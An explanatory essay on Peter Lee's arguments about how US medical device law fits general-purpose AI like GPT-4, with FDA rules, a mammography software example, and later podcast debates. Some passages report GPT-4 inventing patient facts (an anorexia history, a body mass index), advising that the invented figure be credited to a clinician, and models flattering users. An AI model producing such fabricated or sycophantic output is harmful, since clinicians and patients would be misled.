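# Peter Lee on regulating general-purpose AI in medicine

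## How US law treats medical software, and who Peter Lee is

Peter Lee is a computer scientist and Microsoft executive who has argued since 2023 that general-purpose AI models fit poorly into the US rules for medical devices. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, has no single task and can answer open-ended requests on almost any subject. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the device rules, which determine what medical software a company may sell without the agency's permission and what evidence the company must supply for the rest.

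### Lee's career and his access to GPT-4

Lee came to medicine late in his career. According to Microsoft, he worked at Carnegie Mellon University from 1987 to 2010 as a professor and head of computer science, set up a technology office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and joined Microsoft in 2010. He later led Microsoft Research, the company's worldwide laboratories. He is now President, Microsoft Science, and his job is to speed up discovery in physics, biology and medicine with AI. He is not a physician, but he belongs to the National Academy of Medicine and sits on the boards of the Mayo Clinic and of Kaiser Permanente's medical school.

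Peter Lee got access to GPT-4 in autumn 2022, while OpenAI was still developing it in secret under the codename Davinci3. OpenAI and Lee's employer, Microsoft, had both asked him to find out how it might affect healthcare and medical research. In *First Contact*, his chapter of a 2023 book with the journalist Carey Goldberg and the physician Isaac Kohane, Lee writes that he used the system every day for more than six months before its release. Microsoft had a commercial interest in GPT-4, since it was OpenAI's partner and put the model into its Bing search engine. Lee calls himself a "sober, cautious academic" at heart and thinks systems like GPT-4 may be the most important technological advance of his lifetime. He also reports "alarmingly absurd blunders" and leaves open whether GPT-4 should need a licence or certificate and whether government agencies should regulate it.

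### What makes software a medical device

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, broadly defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The product's sophistication doesn't matter at this stage, so tongue depressors and pacemakers both qualify. Software can qualify too if it is sold for a medical purpose, such as a spreadsheet sold to diabetics for calculating their insulin doses, even though spreadsheets are ordinarily office software.

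How the law treats a product therefore depends almost entirely on its intended use, the general purpose that the maker gives it, and the maker cannot settle that with a label alone. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from advertising, statements by the firm's representatives, the product's design or the way the firm distributes it. It may also consider whether the firm knows that people use the product for something else. But if doctors start using an already authorised device for an extra purpose, the firm's knowledge of this does not by itself prove that the firm intends the new use.

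In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that works with users' own health records, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile replied that people will obviously ask it for diagnoses, and that a design without safeguards against this shows intent regardless of the disclaimer. They have a point about the regulation. It protects firms only for devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted and that health professionals use, so it would not protect an unreviewed consumer chatbot. But the regulation allows, and does not require, the FDA to infer intent from design, and Martin and Peile themselves say the agency has left such chatbots alone.

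Software can meet the device definition on its own. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* takes its definition of the category from an international forum of regulators, which describes it as software that serves a medical purpose "without being part of a hardware medical device". This includes a program that analyzes scans on an ordinary hospital computer but not the code inside a pacemaker. The FDA also assesses each function of a product separately, according to *Step 1* of its online questionnaire for developers. One program can therefore contain a diagnostic tool that the agency regulates and an appointment scheduler that it does not.

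### Risk classes and routes to market

Once a product counts as a device, its risk decides how much the FDA will ask for. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for the agency's outside advisers, describes three classes, from Class I (lowest risk) to Class III (highest). Makers can sell most Class I devices with no premarket review at all. Above that there are three main routes:

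- **510(k) notification**, the usual route for Class II. The maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale.
- **De Novo classification**, for a product of low or moderate risk that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval**, for high-risk devices.

People often say "FDA approval" for all of these, but strictly the FDA *clears* a 510(k) device and *approves* only the last group. Under every route, the permission covers the indications for use that the maker has stated, meaning a particular condition in a particular group of patients. A company with permission to sell software for finding breast cancer can't sell it for finding lung cancer without going back to the FDA with evidence for that use.

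### The decision-support exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. The part that matters most for AI concerns clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals about patients. The FDA took almost six years to settle its interpretation of the exemption. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar by agency staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists drafts in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022.

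Critics of that version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected text, which is the current one, on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA made the January 6 revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They also note that Commissioner Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The guidance itself mentions AI only in passing.

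Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of the statute's criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reads them as follows:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors. A single blood glucose result is acceptable input. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device.
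2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement. A ranked list of treatments passes. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies.

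A program that gives one answer instead of a list would normally fail the third criterion. Under the guidance, however, the FDA will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception covers a program that suggests one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and one that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the cardiovascular program instead predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device, because a doctor in a hurry has little chance to check the reasoning.

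This reflects a worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer even when their own judgement would have been better. The FDA distinguishes two ways it can do harm, both more likely in urgent situations: a doctor follows bad advice, or fails to act because no prompt appeared.

Under the fourth criterion, even software that seems harmless can count as a device. One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's medical record, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The program does not analyze images, and the decision is not urgent. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor cannot see what information it took from the record, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which variables determined the result.

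### A mammogram reader as an example

Software that analyzes the mammogram itself fails the first criterion, and the device rules handle it about as well as they can. In November 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1.0 of Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that flags suspected breast cancers. It went through the 510(k) route as a Class II device, with an earlier version of Transpara as its predicate.

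Transpara accepts only mammograms from compatible machines, either ordinary two-dimensional images or the layered images known as tomosynthesis. It marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100, then grades the whole exam from 1 to 10 or as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Under its similarly narrow indication, physicians qualified to read screening mammograms may use it as an aid while they read, but should not base decisions about a patient on its output alone.

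Because the inputs and outputs are this fixed, measuring the error rate is mostly counting. ScreenPoint ran the program on 10,207 exams that were not used in its development, including 1,350 with biopsy-confirmed cancers. The test measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that the program finds, and specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that it correctly passes. On two-dimensional images, sensitivity was 97.4% at a setting with 70% specificity and 80.8% at a stricter setting with 97% specificity. Among 1,000 cancer-free exams, the first setting raises about 300 false alarms and the second about 30, but the second misses more cancers. A hospital can use these figures to decide which trade-off it prefers.

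The company ran these tests itself, and cancers made up 13% of the sample, far more than a screening clinic would see. The federal rule for this type of software, in the eCFR, allows developers to add extra cases from important groups as long as the sample otherwise represents typical patients. The rule also requires evidence that doctors perform better with the software than without it, and a label that describes its inputs, outputs and the situations where it may fail.

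Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of AI on a whole screening programme in a randomised trial called MASAI, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The AI's risk scores also determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, according to Lund University. Transpara's US indication does not include deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram, so good results in Sweden do not entitle a supplier to market it to American hospitals for that purpose.

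The category is now well established. Innolitics' *QDQ · Radiological Computer Assisted Detection/Diagnosis Software For Lesions Suspicious For Cancer*, a list drawn from FDA records, shows 39 clearances up to August 2026, seven of them for ScreenPoint.

### How a general-purpose model differs

Nobody could write a comparable list of inputs and outputs for GPT-4. Lee describes it summarising research papers, writing computer programs, translating, interpreting spreadsheets and composing song lyrics. He also describes a conversation about the diabetes drug metformin in which GPT-4 kept track of what the word "it" referred to. The FDA uses the term "foundation model" for a generative model that can serve many tasks. Developers typically train such a model on so much data that they cannot know everything in the data.

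Users can type anything into a general-purpose model, and the same question may produce different answers at different times. Some answers contain hallucinations, false statements that can look just like true ones. Transpara makes mistakes too, but it only produces scores for breast images, so it will never invent a drug interaction. A general-purpose model might invent one in an otherwise sound answer about something else, and there is no obvious set of 10,207 test cases that would show how often this happens.

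Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended use. Foundation models generally have no medical purpose of their own, according to the FDA, so the question of device status usually arises when another company builds one into a medical product. That company becomes responsible for the product's safety, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model and have little control over later changes to it. By November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device with an "unlocked" model, one that goes on learning after release. It was still looking for a way to assess generative products in 2026, when it published a discussion paper on the subject. Lee had first argued three years earlier that the existing rules fitted such products poorly.

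The FDA illustrates the difficulty with an app in which the user enters a herb and a drug, and the app reports any interactions between them from the medical literature. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because it considers them low-risk. If the app used a generative model, with the same stated purpose and the same inputs, it might go on to recommend a different herb and drug unless the developer controlled it well. It would then be giving a patient treatment advice, which its developer never said it was for.

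## The 2023 argument that GPT-4 does not fit the device rules

Lee made his case about regulation mostly in speech. He gave the fullest version in an interview with his colleague Ashley Llorens, which Microsoft Research (2023) published as a podcast in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He made the rest of his case in a journal article, two public talks and a book, all from the same spring.

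*The AI Revolution in Medicine*, which Lee published with Goldberg and Kohane in April 2023, has a chapter on regulation, but they had little to put in it. "Honestly, we didn't have ideas," Lee said in *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health*, a 2025 podcast with the bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky and two other guests. The three co-authors couldn't see how anyone would regulate GPT-4, so they printed a conversation about regulation with GPT-4 itself, and Lee doubted that any of them was satisfied with that. Most of what the book adds to his argument is in chapters 1 and 2, which are credited to him alone.

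Kohane made one argument that could be mistaken for Lee's. *New book on ChatGPT in medicine* (Greenspun, 2023), a review by a friend of two of the book's authors, summarises it from Kohane's chapter 4. The argument is that a clinical trial usually tests something narrow, while GPT-4 can do a very wide range of things. The FDA probably couldn't run a trial to approve or reject an individual doctor, so it is unlikely to manage one for a language model.

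### Lee's premises

Lee never set his reasoning out as a list, but it comes down to five claims about GPT-4.

1. It has no single medical use. Earlier medical AI did one job, such as reading scans or pulling billing codes out of a doctor's notes. In chapter 1 Lee describes GPT-4 as the first AI that is useful in healthcare without having been built for one particular job. Lee, Bubeck and Petro draw the same line in the New England Journal of Medicine, where *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (2023) treats the medical chatbot as a separate type of AI.
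2. Nobody can list its inputs. In chapter 2 alone Lee gives it the transcript of a doctor's appointment, a baffling statement from a health insurer and two medical journal articles. He also points out in the podcast that people can ask it questions with no known answer, which leaves a tester without an answer key.
3. Its outputs vary. Given the same prompt twice, Lee writes, GPT-4 usually chooses different words "and sometimes even different ideas". OpenAI also kept changing the model. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes the consequence for testing: by the time a traditional trial ends, the tool may no longer exist in the same form.
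4. Its errors are like a person's. They are plausible, and GPT-4 states them with confidence. GeekWire reports that Lee showed an audience at the University of Washington a doctor's note in which GPT-4 had rounded a number down instead of up. The journal article calls this mixture of error and conviction "dangerous". Lee suspects that the errors come from the same ability that makes the system useful, which is making educated guesses, as doctors and nurses do all day.
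5. Nobody trained it for medicine. It still answered more than 90% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly in the authors' tests. Lee thinks it could matter what medical "education" the model has had, just as it matters for a doctor. At a Harvard book talk recorded by Countway Library, Kohane said that nobody outside the companies knew which medical sources had gone into it. He expected the medical establishment to fight over this, because it is very hard to evaluate something "that can opine about anything in medicine".

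Lee thought the FDA was getting close to a "fairly solid framework" for older machine learning, and his own laboratory had been through the agency's process. Microsoft and Adaptive Biotechnologies had built a system that identifies a person's T-cell receptors, the molecules that immune cells use to recognise threats. That task has a single right answer. The developers could also freeze the model's weights (the numbers it had learned in training) and take a fixed product to the FDA.

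Lee said that these methods "do not make sense and don't work for GPT-4". He argued that people should ask how to regulate GPT-4 before asking whether to, because regulating it would be like regulating "a doctor's brain in a box". He asked where you would start if someone handed you the brain of his colleague, the spine surgeon Jim Weinstein, in a box and asked you to validate it. Lee conceded that many listeners would object to the comparison because it treats software as a person. He said he was being deliberately overdramatic to convey how different GPT-4 was from earlier systems.

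The argument rests on GPT-4's open-endedness, meaning its unlimited uses and inputs and the questions without an agreed answer, because freezing or retraining the model would not produce a finite list of things to test. The other claims support the conclusion much less well. OpenAI could freeze a version of GPT-4 too, and Lee says in the same interview that the model is "not learning actively". A tester can measure how much the answers vary by asking each question many times. The lack of medical training applies to only one model, and Lee reports that OpenAI was very interested in building a medically trained version.

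### What he asked for

Lee concluded that, "at least for the time being", the rules have to apply to people and not to machines. He meant everyone who might use GPT-4 at work, including receptionists and insurance adjusters as well as doctors and nurses. He wanted the medical community to decide what counts as appropriate use, and said these decisions "are not a matter for the regulators". If guidelines weren't enough, the profession could enforce them through medical licensing or some other certification. At Harvard he said he wrote the book because doctors had to "take ownership" of whether, when and how to use the technology, and needed to learn about it fast.

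Lee mainly wanted regulators to be patient. He thought it would be a mistake for them to react by imposing rules, and said the subject needed study and debate first. This position is firmer than his position in chapter 1 of the book, where he leaves the question of regulation open.

Lee had a longer-term plan. Microsoft was encouraging universities to research ways of validating a "brain in a box". If they succeeded, the FDA might have the basis for a new kind of medical device, which Lee tentatively called an "AI MD". A validated system could take over some of the responsibility that he wanted people to carry in the meantime.

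This is as close as Lee came in 2023 to proposing that anyone test or license AI like a clinician. He didn't name an exam, a period of supervised practice or a body to award the licence. Llorens brought up exams to point out a problem with them. When a person passes a licensing exam, the examiners can assume that the person has many other human abilities the exam never tests, but they can't assume that of software. Lee agreed. In the 2025 podcast, another guest, Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine, raised the idea of regulating generative AI like a licensed professional, which she credited to Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal.

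Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the book sound more demanding than Lee did. In his foreword, he praised its call for urgent work to "test, certify, and monitor" the uses of GPT-4. The unsigned prologue does include a call for testing "on the widest possible scale".

### One chat, three tasks

Lee's examples in Chapter 2 are a good test of how the device rules apply to a chatbot. He gives GPT-4 the transcript of an appointment with Meg, a 20-year-old student who runs nine miles a day and whose mother and nutritionist are worried about her eating. GPT-4 writes the doctor's note, and later in the conversation it writes a short justification to persuade Meg's insurer to pay for blood tests. In another example, Lee describes a 45-year-old woman in an emergency department with a fever and pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and GPT-4 suggests appendicitis. A doctor could use GPT-4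 for all three tasks in one chat window within a few minutes.

The insurer's letter falls outside device law because, as Stanford Medicine notes, the FDA's authority doesn't cover administrative software. Lee was especially keen on this kind of work, partly because it doesn't "impinge on life-or-death" decisions. But the letter for Meg says that she has "a history of anorexia nervosa", although nobody in the transcript mentions anorexia. It adds that she may have anaemia and an electrolyte imbalance. These are reasonable diagnostic guesses from her irregular heartbeat and the downy hair on her back and arms, but they appear in paperwork that the FDA doesn't review.

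Summarising the record is probably outside device law as well, as long as the software only condenses the record and a doctor can check the summary against it, but it can still be unsafe. When Lee tried the same transcript on an early version of GPT-4, the note gave Meg a body mass index of 14.8, although the transcript didn't include her weight. That figure would put her at about 89 pounds, which is plausible enough that a busy doctor could miss the error.

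Suggesting a diagnosis is the task that device law does cover. Software that does this for doctors can still qualify for the decision-support exemption, but GPT-4 would struggle to meet the criteria, because suspected appendicitis is urgent and the doctor can't know what data the model's suggestion is based on. Even so, whether GPT-4 counts as a device depends on its intended use. A company that built it into a diagnostic product would be selling a device, but OpenAI, which offers the same model as a general assistant, would not, even if the doctor got the same answer from both.

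So device law covers only one of the three tasks, and only when a company sells the software for that task. The FDA's function-by-function approach works well when the developer has kept the functions separate, but in a chat the user can move from one function to another by typing the next sentence.

Some critics think the law already covers too much. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that classing advanced analytical tools as devices could impede or even block their integration into electronic medical records. This is a problem for companies that openly build medical tools, but not for general assistants, which can give similar advice without review.

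Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania later tested whether general-purpose models stay exempt from the device rules. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), they gave clinical scenarios to GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, and found that both readily produced the kind of decision support that would make software a device. This supports Lee's claim that such a model has no single intended use, since calling it a general assistant doesn't limit its output. But the researchers took the result as a sign that formal clinical use would need regulation.

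### Could the FDA use the routes it already has?

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wrote in the medical journal JAMA that the first lesson of earlier technologies was to regulate a new one through a familiar pathway (Gottlieb, 2023). He was discussing devices that use language models trained on clinical data, whereas Lee was discussing a model with no such training and no declared medical purpose. They could both be right, because most of the difficulties Lee describes shrink if a company trains a model for one clinical job and declares that purpose.

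The FDA's position that year was similar. Its spokesman Jim McKinney said in proto.life's *The Urgent Problem of Regulating AI in Medicine* (2023) that the agency would need to weigh a device's benefits and risks "for each desired indication of use". Regulating one use at a time is a decent answer to Lee's question about how anyone would regulate GPT-4. Lee doesn't consider it in the podcast, where he talks about validating the whole brain or nothing. But this approach depends on the company to list the uses, and a company with a general-purpose model has good reason not to.

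### Same premises, opposite conclusion

Bertalan Meskó, who directs the Medical Futurist Institute in Budapest, and Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute wanted regulators to oversee large language models specifically. Meskó accepted much of Lee's description. He told proto.life that these technologies are "different in nature" from earlier AI, and that a generative model will have changed between approval and deployment. He saw this as a challenge that regulators had to meet. In the same article, the law professor Nicholson Price described a partial remedy in which the company tells the FDA in advance what will change and within what limits. If the agency agrees, those changes don't need another review. This suits planned updates better than a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

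Topol doubted that even the older devices had received proper scrutiny. The FDA had authorised about 500 AI models by then, and he complained that their makers disclosed little and that researchers rarely tested them on real patients before wide use. If he is right, Lee was too generous in describing a "fairly solid framework", and GPT-4 looks less like an exception to a system that otherwise works.

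The main disagreement is about what to do until there is a way to validate these models. Lee would rely on the people using them, so it matters how well people catch a machine's mistakes. proto.life describes a study in the journal Radiology in which doctors read mammograms with an AI assistant that sometimes led them to the wrong diagnosis. The accuracy of highly experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 45%, and less experienced ones did worse. The doctors showed this automation bias even though the software did one narrow job that they knew well. A tired doctor reading GPT-4's fluent prose is unlikely to do better, and Lee asks how anyone could tell a good note from a bad one without reviewing it "really carefully".

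Lee's answer was to check the output with a second machine. In chapter 2 he opens a separate session of GPT-4 and asks it to find anything in Meg's note that isn't in the transcript. It picks out the body mass index, which Lee counts as a success. But it also assumes that the number came from her weight and height, and recommends that the note describe it as based on "the clinician's measurement or estimate". A doctor who followed this advice would have attributed an invented number to a clinician. Lee also insists that people must always review the output.

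### Disclaimers and patients

Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and data scientist at Stanford, told proto.life that some apps carry disclaimers saying they aren't diagnostic devices, "but they're essentially doing diagnostic tasks". One product that escaped review was DocsGPT, a chatbot for doctors that Doximity released in test form in February 2023. It did not count as a medical device, on the grounds that doctors weren't supposed to enter sensitive medical information. But it answered questions about medical conditions and calculated measures such as kidney function, and it repeated race-based errors that could harm Black patients.

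Lee doesn't discuss disclaimers in the podcast or in the Harvard talk. His proposal would make the doctor who used DocsGPT answerable for the result, but it would do nothing for patients who use a chatbot on their own, since they have no medical licence to lose. This is a large gap by his own account, because he writes in chapter 1 that most people who use GPT-4 will have no formal medical education.

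### Microsoft's interest in the answer

Price thought it "certainly possible" that putting big technology companies at the centre of discussions about regulation would leave them with less liability. "I assume that's part of what they want," he added. He was speaking about the industry in general, but the point applies to Lee. Rules that apply to doctors but not to the model are convenient for a company that sells the model. In 2021 Microsoft had bought Nuance, which makes software for clinical notes. Lee writes openly that clinical paperwork was a business opportunity for Microsoft, his employer, and he told Llorens that such back-office work was "bread and butter for Microsoft's businesses".

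Lee said at Harvard that Microsoft's public relations staff hated the idea of the book, and that he had worried readers would take it for "sales for Microsoft technologies". Partly for that reason, he brought in Goldberg, an independent journalist. The book also states that Microsoft, OpenAI and Harvard Medical School had no editorial control. These precautions protect the book but not the plea to regulators to hold back, which came in a podcast that Microsoft made.

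Asked at Harvard about fears that AI could end the world, Lee's coauthor Goldberg said she wanted governments and international bodies to take the matter on "yesterday". Lee replied that OpenAI and Microsoft had felt for years that the world wasn't taking the risks seriously, and he was glad people finally were. American hospitals and doctors often earn more by doing more to a patient, so Kohane, another coauthor, expected some of them to resist software that recommends fewer procedures and to present their resistance as concern about catastrophe.

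Lee's description of GPT-4 could be right despite his commercial interest. Daneshjou, who had no stake in selling it, said of generative models that "people don't even have a way to grade the outputs". Lee's conclusion that regulators should therefore be kept out deserves more suspicion, because it benefits Microsoft and is the part of his argument for which he offers the least evidence.

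## Lee's advice to clinicians and health systems, 2023 to 2025

Three or four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a colleague who ran a clinic emailed Lee to praise it. The clinic's receptionist was using it to write after-visit notes to patients. The email set off a "huge internal discussion", and soon afterwards Lee and Kohane decided to write the 2023 book. Lee told this story in 2025 on The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited, a podcast series in which he asked what the book had got right and wrong. No regulator had reviewed ChatGPT for writing patient notes, so any rules on that use had to come from the clinic.

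### Do your own work first

At the 2023 IHI Forum, the conference of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, Lee told doctors and nurses to "do your own work" and then to use generative AI as a "second set of eyes", according to Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023). The order matters because of automation bias. A doctor who examines the patient and settles on appendicitis before consulting the model can compare its answer with their own diagnosis, which they might never form if they asked the model first.

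He also warned the audience not to think of GPT-4 as a traditional computer, since it can't calculate or remember perfectly. People are used to trusting a computer's arithmetic, and that habit is dangerous with GPT-4. Clinicians should expect hallucinations and check for them. The book calls this "trust but verify", a phrase Lee credits to Kohane.

It is less clear that Lee told anyone to begin with administrative work. At the forum he said that early deployments had mostly been administrative because of the risk of hallucinations. Goldberg remembers him predicting from the start that the technology would be "an amazing paper shredder". The first remark is a description and the second a forecast, although his enthusiasm in the book for using AI on paperwork comes close to a recommendation. Starting there is reasonable, because a mistake in a billing letter usually costs money, while a mistaken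 diagnosis can kill a patient. But errors in paperwork can also be serious, as when GPT-4 invented a history of anorexia for Meg in a letter to her insurer.

On the podcast, Stanford dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou gave Lee and his colleagues a better rule, which was that the best uses are those where the user can easily verify the facts. She taught her nurse to write rebuttal letters to insurers by typing in the points to make, having the model write them up, and checking that the letter contained those points and nothing untrue. Meg's letter failed because GPT-4 supplied some of the facts as well as the prose. Following Daneshjou's rule would have caught that problem, which the advice to "start with paperwork" doesn't address.

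### What Lee revised in 2025, and what he didn't

Lee used the series to reassess his book, and he was fairly critical of it. He told Daneshjou that it had "underestimated the magnitude" of bias. Her team had shown that AI models for diagnosing skin disease did significantly worse on brown and black skin, and that further training on diverse images could remove the gap. In the team's later tests of language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the false claim that doctors should use race to calculate kidney function because of differences in muscle mass.

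Kohane thought Lee was conceding too much. At the coauthors' first roundtable, in May 2025, he said that nobody can measure or change the biases of 100,000 doctors, whereas a model's biases are easy to measure and at least partly fixable. This is a good argument for AI in principle, but it depends on someone measuring those biases. Lee said in the same conversation that the best evaluation they had in 2023 was a score on the medical licensing exams, and that since then evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper."

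The book did not cover sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. The early GPT-4 had the opposite fault. Its replies to Lee were scolding, and its stubborn disagreement with Kohane over biology made him trust it more. Lee reported in May 2025 that hallucination rates had fallen dramatically in the basic models, but that the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were hallucinating more. He had once expected retrieval-augmented generation, which feeds the model relevant passages from sources such as the patient's chart, to solve the problem. It helped, but turned out to be "a lot harder" than he had thought, so he still advised checking everything.

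Lee told Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine that existing rules assume a trained doctor or nurse is operating the device, and that the risk seems wider when a consumer is using it. This partly acknowledges a gap in his 2023 proposal, which relied on users who could lose their professional licences. He didn't suggest a solution.

Lee had rejected the idea of licensing AI like a doctor before the book was finished, and he was "still skeptical" two years later. His reason was one he had accepted from Llorens in 2023, that a licensing exam assumes the test-taker has ordinary human qualities. He then asked his coauthors whether he was wrong.

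Kohane could imagine giving an AI more independence as it completed more cases, as hospitals do with trainees, because doctors who often perform a difficult procedure get better results than those who rarely do. But nobody had "the lab" to test the idea in. He also proposed MedLog, a record of every decision an AI contributed to, including the exact version of the model and the data it had. If a model began recommending doses 20% too high, the log could reveal the pattern. Lee compared MedLog to an aircraft's black box and seemed to like it, but didn't commit to it as policy.

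Goldberg was the only one of the three who clearly wanted regulation. She pointed out that biotech companies had flourished in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after the city passed rules on matters such as laboratory waste. Kohane replied that premature rules might target the wrong thing, and hoped health systems would work out for themselves what regulation they needed. Lee was proud of the book's correct prediction that any rule would quickly go out of date. His position was close to his 2023 view that the profession should decide on appropriate use.

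### How well doctors use a second opinion

Lee said in May 2025 that he had expected to see far more use of AI as a second set of eyes, but he had mostly anecdotes. In one, Daneshjou's six-year-old broke her arm, and the hospital's written instructions gave the wrong dose of Tylenol. Daneshjou spotted the error, then gave the document to ChatGPT, which also spotted it. Lee found this validating, since the book had used medication errors as an example. But Daneshjou already knew the answer, and it is harder for a doctor who doesn't know to decide whether to believe the AI.

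In the 2023 mammography experiment, the AI misled even highly experienced radiologists. They had its help while they were reading the mammograms, which is the habit Lee warns against. He recommends that doctors reach their own diagnosis before consulting the AI. The experiment is good evidence that the order matters, but it didn't test whether doctors who have already reached a diagnosis will stick to it when a fluent AI disagrees.

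Sébastien Bubeck, a former colleague of Lee's who had moved to OpenAI, described the reverse problem on the podcast. In a study he cited, doctors working alone diagnosed about 75% of cases correctly and ChatGPT alone diagnosed 90%, but doctors using ChatGPT reached only 80%. According to Microsoft's transcript of the later roundtable, Lee thought Bubeck was saying something profound but hadn't decided what it was. He stressed that it was only one test, and Goldberg wanted to know more about its conditions.

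The large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, published in 2026, is more encouraging, because screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But the trial measured the overall result of using a good program, so it doesn't show what radiologists did when the program was wrong, which is the situation Lee's rule is for.

Daneshjou described another study in which doctors diagnosed skin disease with the help of an AI. In some situations their accuracy improved on all skin tones, but the gap between light and dark skin grew. The doctors relied on the AI more for white patients, even though the researchers had told them it was equally good for everyone. They seem to have checked the AI more or less closely depending on what they already believed about it.

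Bubeck's remedy was to have the AI run continuously in the background and send notifications, so that doctors wouldn't have to type prompts. Kohane agreed that it needed to be in the conversation all the time to understand the context. This might well close the gap between 80% and 90%, but it is hard to reconcile with Lee's advice that doctors finish their own work first, because the software would already be interrupting them.

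Sycophancy could also undermine this advice. If a doctor shows a sycophantic model her diagnosis and asks for a second opinion, it will agree with her. Lee suspected this was connected to Bubeck's puzzle, and doubted that the problem would ever go away completely in medicine, where so much depends on guesses and value judgements. A doctor could avoid this by describing the case without giving her own conclusion, though Lee didn't suggest it.

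Kohane said it wasn't clear that AI-drafted letters to patients saved doctors time when they reviewed the drafts as they were supposed to. Trials of AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the note, had shown no time savings either. He guessed that the doctors in those trials had been unusually meticulous because they knew they were being watched, and said that with other technologies people inspect the output much less once no one is watching. Goldberg disagreed about the scribes. She had watched a doctor try two and thought they obviously saved work. If Kohane is right, though, at least some of the savings come from skipping the check that Lee's advice depends on.

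In August 2025, Goldberg asked Lee whether he would accept a doctor who didn't use generative AI. Lee said that for a complex or mysterious case, he would want the doctor to use it and would also be using it himself.

### Leaving it to the hospital

If individual doctors can't be relied on to catch the errors, the hospital is the obvious next place to look. But in Microsoft Research's *Coauthor roundtable* (2025), which ended the series on 21 August, Lee admitted that the book had been "fixated on the individual doctor or nurse or patient" and that he had never stepped back to think about the whole health system.

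Lee's guests disliked how hospitals were governing AI. Sara Murray, the chief health AI officer at UC San Francisco, said that on her rounds she gave complex cases to ChatGPT, told it her own thinking and asked what else to consider. This is almost exactly what Lee recommends, but Kohane pointed out that she was strictly regulating AI at her hospital while using it on her own phone. Vardit Ravitsky, who runs the Hastings Center for Bioethics, was surprised that each institution was deciding alone what to buy, and that nobody was collecting information on who used which tools and what the results were.

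Ravitsky was also surprised by how many hospitals saw no duty to tell patients that an AI was recording them. Her research shows why a hospital might prefer to keep quiet. She and her colleagues surveyed hundreds of people about electronic messages from clinicians. Respondents preferred the messages written by AI, which were longer and seemed more caring, but were less satisfied once they learned that AI had written them. If the researchers told them nothing, they were as satisfied as if a human had written the message. Ravitsky thinks hospitals should tell patients anyway, at least until AI replies become normal. She also worries about "AI exceptionalism", since patients rarely learn whether their human doctor is tired or out of date. Goldberg had no interest in informed consent for AI. Lee asked good questions about disclosure but didn't say what he would require.

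Adams was leading the National Academy of Medicine's work on a code of conduct for AI in healthcare. Her group compared about 60 existing sets of principles and found that surprisingly few made improving human health a priority or included monitoring the AI once it was in use. The academy published a draft in 2024 and revised it after public comment. The draft condenses a longer list of principles into six commitments, short enough for people to remember under pressure. They include sharing the benefits and risks fairly, and giving patients and staff a real say at every stage. Adams wants organisations to use the code as a "touchstone" for writing their own. That makes it easy to adopt, but a hospital could endorse all six commitments and still not know which tests to run on a chatbot.

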